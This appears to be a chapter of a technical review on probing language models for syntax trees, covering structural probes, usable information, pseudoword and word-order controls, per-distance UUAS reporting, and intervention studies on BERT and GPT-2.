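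$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.085$$

bits, so the first coin supplies −0.085 bits.

With unlimited data, and under certain technical conditions, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information if the learner's family contains the true distribution, and to usable information if it does not. Ease of extraction is how quickly the measure rises as data is added. Pimentel and Cotterell computed the measure at 50 dataset sizes, from one example to a whole treebank, for tags and dependency labels in four languages. On English tags, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as they should if both identify the word. On English dependency labels with very little data, the measure was negative for BERT and related models but positive for fastText, because probes on high-dimensional vectors overfitted the few examples.

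This framework explains the negative gains in the eleven-language table. Mutual information cannot be negative, but negative gains are unsurprising for a learner with a small treebank. However, a result now depends on the prior and the amount of data as well as on the family.

### What happens as the rank grows

For structural probes, the natural family $\mathcal{V}_k$ contains every distance map of rank *k* or less. The tree probabilities from the previous section turn its distances into predictions. Distance maps alone lack optional ignorance, so each family also includes all predictors that ignore the vectors and give a fixed probability to each tree of a given size. These predictors can favour edges between neighbouring words. A map that uses only word position provides no usable information, because it can't outperform the best of these fixed predictors.

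A matrix of rank at most *k* also has rank at most *k* + 1, so each family contains the one before it:

$$\mathcal{V}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{V}_2 \subseteq \dots \subseteq \mathcal{V}_d$$

The lowest expected loss over a larger set cannot be higher, which gives

$$H_{\mathcal{V}_{k+1}}(T \mid R) \le H_{\mathcal{V}_k}(T \mid R)$$

Xu and colleagues prove that when one family of predictors contains another, the larger family predicts at least as well. Usable information could still fall, because the larger family may also predict better without the vectors. Here the fixed predictors, which ignore the vectors, are the same at every rank, so $H_{\mathcal{V}_k}(T \mid \varnothing)$ does not change with *k* and usable information never falls as the rank grows.

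That holds for the whole population of sentences and for the best matrix of each rank. A measured curve can still fall, because a larger matrix may overfit a treebank or training may miss the best solution. UUAS can fall even without these problems, because the matrix with the lowest loss need not recover the most edges.

### Linear and non-linear changes to the vectors

Suppose someone multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix *A*. A probe can undo this by using $BA^{-1}$ in place of *B*:

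$$BA^{-1}(Ah_i - Ah_j) = B(h_i - h_j)$$

If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms BERT's space, replacing the probe matrix $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ keeps every probe distance the same. Because $BA^{-1}$ has the same rank as $B$, the population result is unchanged at full rank and at any lower limit. Stretching some axes of the space tenfold and tilting the others would therefore not alter that result, although it could affect gradient descent and would change penalties on the size of the weights. A structural probe thus shows only that some linear transformation of BERT's space has distances resembling those of a tree, and it reveals little about distances in the original space.

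Non-linear changes are another matter. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a property but little usable information if it encodes the property in a highly non-linear way. Extending the example of numbered sentences gives an extreme case for trees. Replace the vector of word *i* in sentence number *m* with

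$$g(h_i) = (i,\ m,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0)$$

If the original vectors are all different, so are the new ones, and the change is reversible. Anyone with a list of the sentences could look up number *m* and parse it, so mutual information is intact. But two words of the same sentence share the same *m*, which cancels when the probe subtracts their vectors:

$$g(h_i) - g(h_j) = (i-j,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0)$$

A distance map of any rank now depends only on how far apart the words are in the sentence. Its best possible output is the left-to-right chain, which scores 48.9 on the Penn Treebank, and its usable information is zero. Reversing *g* restores the original score, so a non-linear change can also create usable information for a distance map.

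### Claims about the vectors and claims about a family

Few interesting claims are about the representation alone. Two properties of the representation alone are its mutual information with syntax trees and whether two sentences ever share the same vectors. Both are the same for nearly every model and layer, trained or not, so neither could show that BERT learned syntax.

A structural probe supports a narrower claim, for example that some distance map of rank 64 recovers about 80 per cent of the edges in newspaper English from a given layer. This is a fact about the vectors only if the claim specifies the probe family. "Layer 15 encodes more syntax than layer 20" could be true for distance maps and false for attention probes. Rankings sometimes change with the family. In Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues' experiments, one-hot vectors scored higher than BERT's with the simplest linear probes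 but lower with more complex ones.

Even a claim that names the probe family does not show whether the vectors already represent a tree or only contain the information a probe needs to build one. If BERT's vectors recorded only position and word class, and a rank-64 map could turn these into trees, the usable information would be high, as its definition requires. Pimentel and colleagues would then be right, within that family, that learning the task and finding it encoded are the same thing. A researcher who wants to separate the two has to condition on position and word class, and the answer will depend on which cues the baseline includes.

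The choice of probe family must be justified by something outside the experiment. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* justifies attention probes on the grounds that a transformer's own attention heads have the same form. Distance maps have no such counterpart in the model. The argument for them is that so simple a relationship would be unlikely to hold by accident, so a high score is more informative than a low one. A low score counts against the hypothesis that the vectors store trees as distances, but another probe family might still recover the trees.

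## Checking for reliance on word meaning and word order

Random labels test only a probe's ability to memorise particular words. They cannot detect a probe that builds trees from real cues, for example by joining neighbouring words or linking each verb to a plausible subject, because these rules don't help predict random labels.

Researchers can check whether a probe relies on word meaning or word order by altering the test sentences to remove one of these cues while keeping the correct trees the same. If the score drops, the cue was probably contributing to it. They can also leave the sentences unchanged and group their edges by how much the cue helps. Researchers can remove word meaning by substituting other words in the same positions. Word order is harder to alter because reordering an English sentence usually changes its tree, so they compare short edges with long ones or insert extra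 words between a head and its dependent.

### Pseudowords

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed meaning from sentences by replacing words with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. For example, "The dog chases cats" might become "The blick drunts frands", which has the same syntax tree. They named the altered text after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

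They took pseudowords from a database and inflected them with hand-written rules, which produced 1,361 word types. They then replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank if they had a pseudoword with the same detailed part of speech, such as plural noun. Function words and endings such as "-s" and "-ing" stayed. Their list of verb forms has no past tenses, so some ordinary verbs must have stayed too.

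Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained the probes only on ordinary sentences and applied them to the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They used DSpr. to score the structural probe and UUAS to score the parser-style probe, which has the same matrix but is trained with a parsing loss.

### The majority tree

Besides the left-to-right chain, they used a stronger baseline, the majority tree, which also doesn't depend on the words. For each sentence length, they counted how often each pair of positions shares an edge in the training trees, then chose the spanning tree with the highest total count.

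Suppose that the training data contain 100 four-word sentences, with 300 edges between them.

| Positions | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with this edge | 60 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 65 | 55 |

The majority tree consists of the edges 2–3, 2–4 and 1–2. It recovers 195 of the 300 edges, or 65 per cent, compared with 185 for the chain, and no other single tree for this sentence length would recover more in the training data. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the chain for sentences of more than 40 words, which are too rare to give reliable counts.

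The baseline does well partly because there are so few possible trees without directions or labels. As they point out, a five-word sentence has 125, but just over a billion once each edge has a direction and one of 36 labels.

The majority tree is a less demanding baseline for DSpr., because it maximises the number of correct edges rather than the agreement between rankings. A table of the average tree distance between each pair of positions would probably score higher. A probe's lead over the majority tree in DSpr. may therefore overstate how much the probe gains from the words.

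### What the pseudowords changed

Every probe did worse on the altered sentences. With the parser-style probe, the three models lost 15.4 UUAS points on average. They still beat the baselines, and BERT's lead over the fastText baseline was 20.4 points. That baseline joins a fastText vector for each word to one of BERT's vectors for its position, so the probe receives each word's identity and position but no information about its context. The lead is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain more than separate words and positions. But any network that mixes information between words might achieve some of this lead, and the study doesn't compare BERT with an untrained network.

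With the structural probe, the models' leads were smaller to begin with. On ordinary sentences, BERT beat the majority tree by only 0.078 in DSpr., and pseudowords reduced this lead to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584. The majority tree has the same score on both versions of the text, so BERT's score fell by only 0.041, although this was 53 per cent of its lead.

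Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use semantic cues. They leave open whether the models encode syntax, because the drop in performance may be due to a weakness of the probes. A matrix fitted to the vectors of ordinary words may fail on the unusual vectors of pseudowords, even if those vectors encode the tree in some other way.

To settle this, they propose also training the probes on pseudoword sentences, which would take more pseudowords than they had. If the score recovered, the vectors must have contained enough information to rebuild the trees, and the original probe must have depended on something the pseudowords disturbed. If the score stayed low, the model's vectors would contain less usable syntax for unknown words, but the question would remain open for ordinary words. The same test should be run on an untrained network, since a retrained probe could also learn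 to parse from endings and function words.

Two other problems probably inflate the drop. The first is that some trees depend on meaning. In "She eats cake with a fork", "fork" attaches to "eats", but in "She eats cake with a filling", "filling" attaches to "cake". Both sentences could become "She drunts blick with a frand", and even a perfect parser could not determine which tree the treebank has. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell are therefore too strict in expecting a truly syntactic probe to do just as well on the altered text.

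The other problem is that when a model split a word into several pieces, the probe received only the vector of the first piece. Such splits are probably more common with pseudowords. In GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, that vector cannot reflect an ending in a later piece, whereas in BERT and RoBERTa it can, because they process text in both directions. GPT-2 may therefore have fallen below the chain baseline as much because the probe lacked information about word endings as because the words lacked meaning.

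### Nonsense made of real words

Arps and colleagues came closer to the proposed training experiment, although they probed for constituency trees. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with other real words, then trained and tested probes on the altered text. Each replacement had to occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. With two thirds of the words replaced, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group".

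Their linear probes rebuilt whole trees with phrase labels. The table gives the labelled F1 score, which counts a phrase as correct only if both its span and its label are right. Random BERT has BERT's input vectors but random transformer weights.

| Training text | Test text | RoBERTa | BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| Two thirds replaced | Ordinary | 78.3 | 74.6 | 48.0 |
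| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa loses 9.8 points from the first row to the last, but random BERT loses 6.7. Much of the drop therefore has little to do with what pretraining put into the vectors. BERT is the fairer match for random BERT, and its lead shrinks only from 29.1 points to 24.9. A simpler task, naming the smallest phrase that contains two given words, shows an even steadier lead. In the published paper, Arps and colleagues report that RoBERTa's accuracy on it falls from 82.8 to 77.4, while its lead over random BERT goes from 23.4 points to 23.1. (A preprint gave 84.4 for ordinary text.)

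The models do much better on this test than on the pseudoword test, but this test is easier. The replacement rule removes the fit in meaning between words such as "publishing" and "group", but every replacement word appears in exactly the same grammatical role somewhere in the treebank. A probe that has memorised where particular words tend to attach can therefore still use that knowledge. Pseudowords remove both the fit in meaning and these cues about attachment.

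The altered text also contains errors such as "did rejected", and Arps and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may come from ungrammatical sentences. They did not report scores for a probe trained on ordinary text and tested on altered text, the direct counterpart of the pseudoword test, so it is unclear how much of the better result is due to retraining.

### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

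*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, tested for reliance on word order. The study used layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and trained both structural and Polar Probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. It then checked for each gold edge in the test sentences whether the predicted spanning tree contained it, and sorted the edges by three properties:

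- the linear distance between the two words, which is 1 for neighbours;
- the depth of the head in the tree;
- the surprisal of each word, which is higher the less probable the model finds the word in its context.

The probe's accuracy fell as linear distance and depth increased. For heads ten levels deep, the probe was about as accurate as the raw vectors with no trained matrix. Surprisal had little effect. Because these properties are related, the researchers also trained a classifier on all of them to predict which edges the probe would recover. Distance and depth again mattered most.

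Long edges in natural text differ from short ones in many ways, so the researchers also generated 80,000 artificial sentences and examined the edge between subject and verb. In some, adverbs separate the two words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs leave the edge between "mouse" and "moves" in place and add no competing noun. At a linear distance of 3, the structural probe's accuracy had already dropped by 0.4 (perfect accuracy is 1). A representation that stored tree distances faithfully should not change this much when two or three adverbs are added. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly.

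Other sentences put a second noun next to the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves". Even with one such noun, the Polar Probe got more parses wrong than right, typically by joining the verb to both nouns. It did better when the nouns differed in number, so that only the subject agreed with the verb, and worse when the verb had an ungrammatical form. The vectors evidently contain some information about agreement, but a probe could use that information to choose between two nearby nouns without reading a tree.

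Words that are deeper in the tree can also be closer together in the sentence. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", "fox" and "chases" are deeper than "cat" and "moves", but they are next to each other. The probe recovered the inner pairs of such sentences better than the outer ones, which suggests that linear distance matters more than depth. For the innermost pair, the raw vectors did as well as either probe.

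The probes still recovered far more edges than a baseline that used linear distance with some random noise, so they are not just joining neighbouring words. But they could be combining distance with word class, which none of the study's baselines tested. The researchers suggest several causes for the failures, including treebanks in which most of the training edges are short, trees stored in a non-linear form, and errors by the language models. Training on the artificial sentences would help to distinguish the first cause from the others.

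They also expect probes to generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep edges, because surprisal made little difference. The pseudoword results are a reason for caution about this prediction. Improbable words in web text are usually still familiar words in sentences that make sense, so the surprisal result may not carry over to nonsensical sentences.

### Which relations lose accuracy with distance

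The August 2026 study by Vigneaux and colleagues examines the effect of distance separately for each grammatical relation. Their regression on BERT-base predicts a relation's recovery rate, between 0 and 1, as

$$1.045 - 0.252\,\bar{\ell} + 0.163\,s - 0.082\,H$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the mean logarithm of the linear distance, *s* is its standard deviation, and *H* is the similarity-adjusted entropy of the relation's heads, in bits, which is the measure of variety mentioned in the first section. If the other terms stay the same, doubling every distance lowers the predicted recovery by about 17 points, and one more bit of entropy lowers it by about 8.

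The coefficients have the same signs for DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B as for BERT, although the coefficient for the spread of distances is not significant for ModernBERT. Vigneaux and colleagues first measured similarity between words with fastText vectors. When they used BERT's own vectors instead, the coefficient for entropy barely changed, from −0.082 to −0.081.

They also repeated the regression on the RoBERTa variant trained on scrambled sentences. The coefficient for distance shrank to −0.002, which they take as evidence that neither their edge scoring nor the treebank alone produces the effect. This control is weaker than it looks because the probe recovers so few edges from the scrambled model that accuracy has very little room to fall with distance.

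The most interesting exceptions are complement clauses, as in "I think he needs cookies", where "needs" attaches to "think". These edges span the widest range of distances, yet the probe recovers them almost equally well across that range. A probe that relied on nearness alone would miss the long ones. Word class may help, since both words are usually verbs, but the pattern at least shows that long distances do not always prevent recovery. The probe also recovers long edges better from later layers, which suggests that the model's own computation contributes to their recovery.

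### Equal tree distances, unequal probe distances

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, from May 2026, held the tree distance between two words fixed and tested whether the probe's distance still changed. It used 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families. Each of its 1,000 test items consists of three questions:

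- "What did she see him eat?" (bare)
- "What did she expect him to eat?" (infinitival)
- "What did she think he ate?" (finite)

In all three, the pronoun before the last verb is one edge away from that verb. Automatic parsing showed that this distance was constant in 98.8 per cent of the items. A probe that measured only tree distance would therefore give about the same value each time.

Instead, the two words were closer together in the finite question than in the bare one, and further apart in the infinitival one. This held at a majority of layers in each of the 13 models. Typical probe distances are 2 to 3, and the median change ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 for finite questions and from +0.08 to +0.31 for infinitival ones. Linear distance can explain the infinitival increase, because "to" separates the two words, but not the finite decrease, because the words are adjacent in both finite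 and bare questions.

The researchers explain the pattern with phases, which in Minimalist syntax are stretches of a sentence that the grammar completes as units. On their account, a finite clause puts the pronoun and the verb in a shared phase, which draws them together. A simpler possibility is that "he ate" pairs a subject pronoun with a past-tense verb, a combination common in the probe's training data, whereas "him eat" looks less like a subject and its verb.

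A control used "expect" as the main verb in both the finite question ("What did she expect he ate?") and the infinitival one, so the main verb's meaning could not explain a difference between them. The infinitival distance was still larger in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. But in four of them (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), the finite distance was no longer below the bare baseline. The only remaining effect in those four is a larger distance when "to" intervenes, which linear distance also predicts.

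The researchers then kept the sentence the same but replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb, swapping the vector of a verb like "expect" for that of a verb like "think", or the reverse. They measured the distance between the pronoun and its verb, and the distance between "what" and the pronoun. Phase theory predicts that the two distances move in opposite directions. They did so for both replacements in 8 of the 13 models and for at least one replacement in 11.

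The words stay the same, so "to" and the form of the pronoun cannot explain these shifts. The shifts show that information about the main verb reaches the later words and changes their probe distances. That information could be a phase structure, or just an expectation about what kind of clause follows "think". Either way, probe distances reflect more than the tree distances the probe was trained on.

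### Scores on newer models

Newer and larger models have not produced higher tree-recovery scores. In the phase study, each model's best layer had a UUAS between 56 and 67 per cent on the English Web Treebank. Limisiewicz and Mareček's standard probe reached 82.3 with BERT-large on the same treebank. Of the models Vigneaux and colleagues tested on the Penn Treebank, the newest, ModernBERT, scored 76.2 and the largest, GPT-J-6B, scored 78.3, both below BERT-base.

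All 13 models in the phase study process text from left to right, so a word's vector cannot reflect the words after it. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-2 and GPT-J have the same limitation and trail BERT-base by only three or four points. Differences in how the studies prepared their text and trained their probes may also contribute. Until someone runs one procedure on all of these models, the lower scores are weak evidence that recent models encode less syntax.

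### Reporting UUAS by edge length

A single UUAS hides the effect of distance because most edges are short. In the development section of the Penn Treebank, determiners, adjectives and nouns that modify other nouns make up 27 per cent of the 33,686 edges that Vigneaux and colleagues scored, and nine in ten of these edges span three words or fewer. Adverbial clauses, complement clauses and parataxis (loosely joined clauses) have the longest edges but make up only 2.7 per cent of the total, so a probe could miss all of them and still score 97.

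The remedy is to calculate UUAS separately for each linear distance ℓ, as the share of gold edges of that length that the predicted trees contain. If $n_\ell$ of the *N* gold edges have length ℓ, the overall score is the weighted average

$$\mathrm{UUAS} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{n_\ell}{N}\,\mathrm{UUAS}_\ell$$

The invented figures below show two probes with the same overall score.

| Linear distance | Gold edges | Chain | Probe A | Probe B |
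|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 3–5 | 180 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| 6 or more | 130 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 69.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 49.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Probe A finds almost every edge between adjacent words but misses two thirds of the longest edges. Probe B gives much better evidence that the vectors encode trees, because how close words are in the sentence cannot explain its score on long edges.

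The score for each length should be reported with the share of predicted edges of that length that are correct. The chain recovers every edge between neighbours, but only 49 per cent of the edges it draws are correct. If probe A drew 580 edges between neighbours and 470 were correct, its share would be 81 per cent, and the other 110 would have taken the place of longer edges. This share shows the bias towards neighbours that *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found.

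Recovery rates are also imprecise in rows with few edges. Vigneaux and colleagues accept a distance for a given relation if it has at least five edges, but five independent edges give a standard error of 22 percentage points when the true recovery rate is one half. Wider bins for long edges reduce this error. Edges from the same sentence are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole sentences.

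Each bin also needs its own baselines. The chain baseline links only neighbouring words, so it scores zero on longer edges and beating it there proves little. The majority tree and an untrained network are harder to beat, and a probe given only word class and position would test directly whether those two cues are enough. If there is enough data, the long edges should be split by relation, since complement clauses and adverbial clauses are similar in length but are recovered at very different rates.

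## Checking whether the model uses the recovered trees

A tree is readable from a model's vectors if some probe can recover it, and selectively readable if the probe also does much better on real trees than on a control task. Neither result shows that the model uses the tree, which requires separate evidence that the model's predictions depend on it.

Selectivity is relevant only to the two claims about reading. Hewitt and Liang compute it from two sets of labels and the frozen vectors of one layer. Deleting every layer above that one would leave the model unable to predict words, but the probe's selectivity would be unchanged. To test whether a model uses its trees, researchers have compared probe scores with grammatical performance across models, or changed a model's vectors and checked whether its predictions changed.

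### Probe scores and grammar in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models with higher tree-recovery scores also do better on tests of grammar. It covers 32 open-weight models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right (including GPT-2 and Llama 3), seven process it in both directions (including RoBERTa), and four are versions of T5, which combines the two designs.

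They trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank, using trees from an automatic parser:

- a structural probe with 256 rows;
- Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe;
- a head-word probe, which also has 256 rows but learns to pick each word's head.

The first two probes are scored by UUAS, and the head-word probe is scored by UAS, which also requires the direction of each edge to be right. To reduce the influence of word meaning, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vector at the layer under study.

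The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. One pair is "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues ran their probes on the acceptable sentences and fitted a regression across the 32 models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{syntax probe score} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{control probe score} + \varepsilon$$

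They fitted it with and without the control term.

### A control for the quality of the vectors

A model with better vectors overall might score higher on both the probe and BLiMP without using any trees. To control for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a linear control probe to reproduce the distances between words' GloVe vectors. GloVe, like fastText, gives each word type one fixed vector, so these distances reflect word meaning and not sentence structure. The control probe compares only words with the same part of speech, so separating nouns from verbs doesn't improve its score.

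Random labels measure how much a probe can memorise. The score on GloVe distances reflects the model more, because these distances are a real property of words that good vectors should contain. Agarwal and colleagues use this control to explain differences between models, not to judge one probe on one model. It cannot detect memorisation, since a probe could also memorise where each word lies in GloVe's space.

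To check that the control probe ignores context, they had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of 500 words. A word's vectors varied between sentences, but this variation almost vanished after the probe's projection. The check would have been stronger if they had compared this variation with the variation between different words, because a projection that shrinks all differences also shrinks those due to context.

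The table gives the results for all of BLiMP. Adjusted R² is the share of variation between models that the regression explains, corrected for the number of predictors, which can make it slightly negative.

| Predictor | Coefficient | p | Adjusted R² | Coefficient with control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.214 |
| Orthogonal probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
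| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 | 0.700 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 | – | – |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 | – | – |

A 10-point increase in the structural probe's UUAS is associated with an increase of only 1.3 points on BLiMP, and this association could be due to chance. The only significant predictor is a control probe, and its coefficient is very small.

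Of the 13 phenomena, the syntax probes significantly predict accuracy only on anaphor agreement, the choice between words such as "himself" and "herself". The coefficient is 0.165 for the structural probe (p = 0.019) and 0.173 for the orthogonal one (p = 0.002), while the head-word probe shows no such link. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the result is spurious, because the control probe predicts accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (p = 0.009).

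That argument is weaker than it sounds, because irregular forms are largely facts about individual words, which a probe for word meaning might well pick up. The control also does not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it leaves the structural probe's coefficient almost unchanged, at 0.168. A better reason for doubt is that the study tested many combinations of probe and phenomenon. All three coefficients are also slightly negative for subject–verb agreement and for questions with a displaced "what" or "who", where trees should matter most.

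### What a missing correlation can show

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes "does not at all" predict performance on such tests. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 32 models. The regression for the structural probe implies a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.57. This rules out a strong correlation but not a moderate one. For subject–verb agreement, the correlation is about −0.20, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.16, which allows at most a weak positive correlation. Both intervals should be wider, because the models include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5, which are not independent.

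The result is good evidence against using UUAS to rank models by their command of grammar, but much weaker evidence about whether any one model uses trees. Suppose all 32 models compute agreement from a tree and encode the necessary edges well enough. Their BLiMP scores could still differ because of vocabulary or training data, and their UUAS because of edges that BLiMP doesn't test. The correlation would then be near zero even though every model used its trees. A high correlation wouldn't prove that models use trees either, since larger models might just be better at both.

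Agarwal and colleagues also checked, within each model, whether the structural probe recovered the critical edge in four of the hardest BLiMP sets, such as the edge between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the sets, for most models, one of the two succeeded where the other failed on roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the pairs. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds the edge half the time, and its successes are independent of the model's, the two will disagree on half the pairs however good the model is.

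They then compared the UUAS of sentences in pairs that a model got right with the UUAS of sentences in pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose average UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right.

The probe also measures the critical edge between "prints" and "aggravate" partly from a vector that cannot have influenced the model's choice of verb. A left-to-right model assigns a probability to "aggravate" before it reads the word, when the word's vector does not exist yet. Models that read in both directions score each word with that word hidden, so they too choose the verb from different vectors than the ones the probe uses. This makes a mismatch between edge and answer less surprising.

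### Changing BERT's vectors through a probe

A more direct test is to change the tree that a probe reads from the vectors and see whether the model's predictions change to match. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, did this with BERT-large and ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

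The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a syntactic probe on one layer, using 5,000 treebank sentences.
2. Run BERT on the ambiguous sentence up to that layer.
3. Pick one of the two trees and adjust the vectors, with the probe fixed, until the probe's loss on that tree stops falling.
4. Pass the adjusted vectors through the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of plural words such as "were" and singular words such as "was".

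For a linear structural probe, the third step has a simple form. If the predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is too small, gradient descent moves $h_i$ in the direction

$$B^\top B\,(h_i - h_j)$$

and if it is too large, in the opposite direction. These moves stay within the dimensions that *B* keeps. Tucker and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales every coordinate separately, so their changes could also spill into other dimensions.

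They tried a depth probe, a linear distance probe, and distance probes with two and three layers. The three-layer distance probe worked best. When they changed the vectors towards the plural tree, the probability of plural words rose significantly at layers 6 to 14 and some others. At layers 4 to 21, it was significantly higher than after a change towards the singular tree. The linear distance probe had a weaker effect in the same direction, and the depth probe had no consistent effect. The paper plots the sizes of these effects but does not give them as numbers.

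The comparison between the two trees serves as the control intervention. It is a good control because both changes disturb the same sentence in a similar way, so general damage to the vectors should largely cancel out. The probe also never sees BERT's predictions during training, so it cannot have learned to steer them. But no control moved the vectors equally far in a random direction, or along directions from a non-syntactic probe.

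A successful change shows that BERT uses something the distance probe detects, but that may not be the tree. The probe may distinguish the two readings by a simpler cue, such as whether BERT predicts a plural verb. Changing that cue would alter both the probe's tree and BERT's choice between "was" and "were".

The same method had no consistent effect on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. When the model was given the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and the question "Who was desperate?", its answers depended more on which layer was changed than on which tree was chosen.

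### When the probe and the model read different copies

A negative result like this can arise even if the model uses syntax. Suppose each vector contains two copies of the tree, and the probe reads one while BERT's later layers read the other. Adjusting the vectors through the probe changes only the copy the probe reads, so the predictions stay the same.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) looked for duplicate copies of syntactic information in BERT-base. They estimated how much information each half of a vector carries about a word's depth in the tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and 2.7 for the whole vector, so most of the information is in both halves. This alone is weak evidence of two usable copies, because half a vector may be enough to identify the word and its sentence,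 which together determine the depth.

To fix this, they hid a random part of each vector from the probe during training, which forces the probe to use as many copies of the information as possible. Changes made through these dropout probes affected the predictions of both the original BERT and a question-answering version more than changes made through ordinary probes. In the question-answering version, ordinary depth probes gave noisy results and ordinary distance probes showed a small effect, while dropout probes showed a clear effect, particularly for sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall". The control was again a change towards the other tree, and the paper shows the effect sizes only in plots.

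Dropout made the probes worse at recovering trees but better at changing the model's predictions. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. However, dropout probes spread their changes over more of the vector, and a control of equal size would have shown whether this alone adds to the effect.

In two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no change in syntax shifted the predictions by more than one percentage point. One of these models had 93 per cent accuracy on its test set, so good performance on a language task doesn't guarantee that a model uses syntax the probes can detect.

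In a last experiment, Tucker and colleagues shifted the question-answering model's vectors towards the correct tree, which improved its answers to 288 difficult prompts. The later layers can evidently use such information when it is supplied, but this doesn't establish whether they rely on it in ordinary text.

### Unfinished trees in GPT-2

A left-to-right model predicts each word before the sentence is complete, so any tree it uses must be unfinished. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, built probes for such partial trees and tested them on GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. Their probes imitate a parser that keeps partial trees on a stack and, after each word, either links the top two or moves on to the next word.

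The geometric probe makes these decisions from structural-probe distances and depths. A more flexible probe uses a multilayer perceptron, and a third doesn't use the stack.

The test sentences began like "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". Eisape and colleagues shifted GPT-2's vectors towards the partial tree for one of these readings before the model predicted the next words. For comparison, they measured a full stop, which fits neither tree, and continuations that fit both.

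Changes made through the perceptron probe had the predicted effect. At layer 2 of the smaller model, where the effect was strongest, continuations such as "went on" became about eight times as likely on average. The paper equates this with 3 nats, but 3 nats would be a twentyfold increase, so the unit is probably bits. Effects on the comparison continuations were harder to interpret, and Eisape and colleagues call the effects they found small in absolute terms.

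Steering GPT-2 with the geometric probe did not have the expected effect. This result is the most relevant to structural probes because an ordinary structural probe on GPT-2 XL matched BERT-base, with a DSpr. of 0.85. A probe can therefore recover distances well even when there is no evidence that the model uses them. GPT-2 may still use them, since the geometric probe may have read the wrong copy of the distances or converted them poorly into parsing decisions.

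### Larger models and stricter controls

Studies of larger models have run similar experiments but have not repeated these. The phase study, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, included a control for the main-verb swaps described earlier, in which the new verb took the same kind of clause as the original. The main swaps typically moved probe distances by 0.2 to 0.6, while the control swaps had smaller effects with no consistent sign. But the experiment measured probe distances, not the model's predictions, and the researchers leave open whether the model's behaviour depends on what the probe reads.

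*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) measures how changing a model's vectors affects its predictions. Moving the vectors along the probe's directions in the middle layers raised the probability of the correct word, and moving them the opposite way lowered it. However, the probe was trained on relations of meaning, such as where objects lie in a described scene, so the result is not direct evidence about syntax trees.

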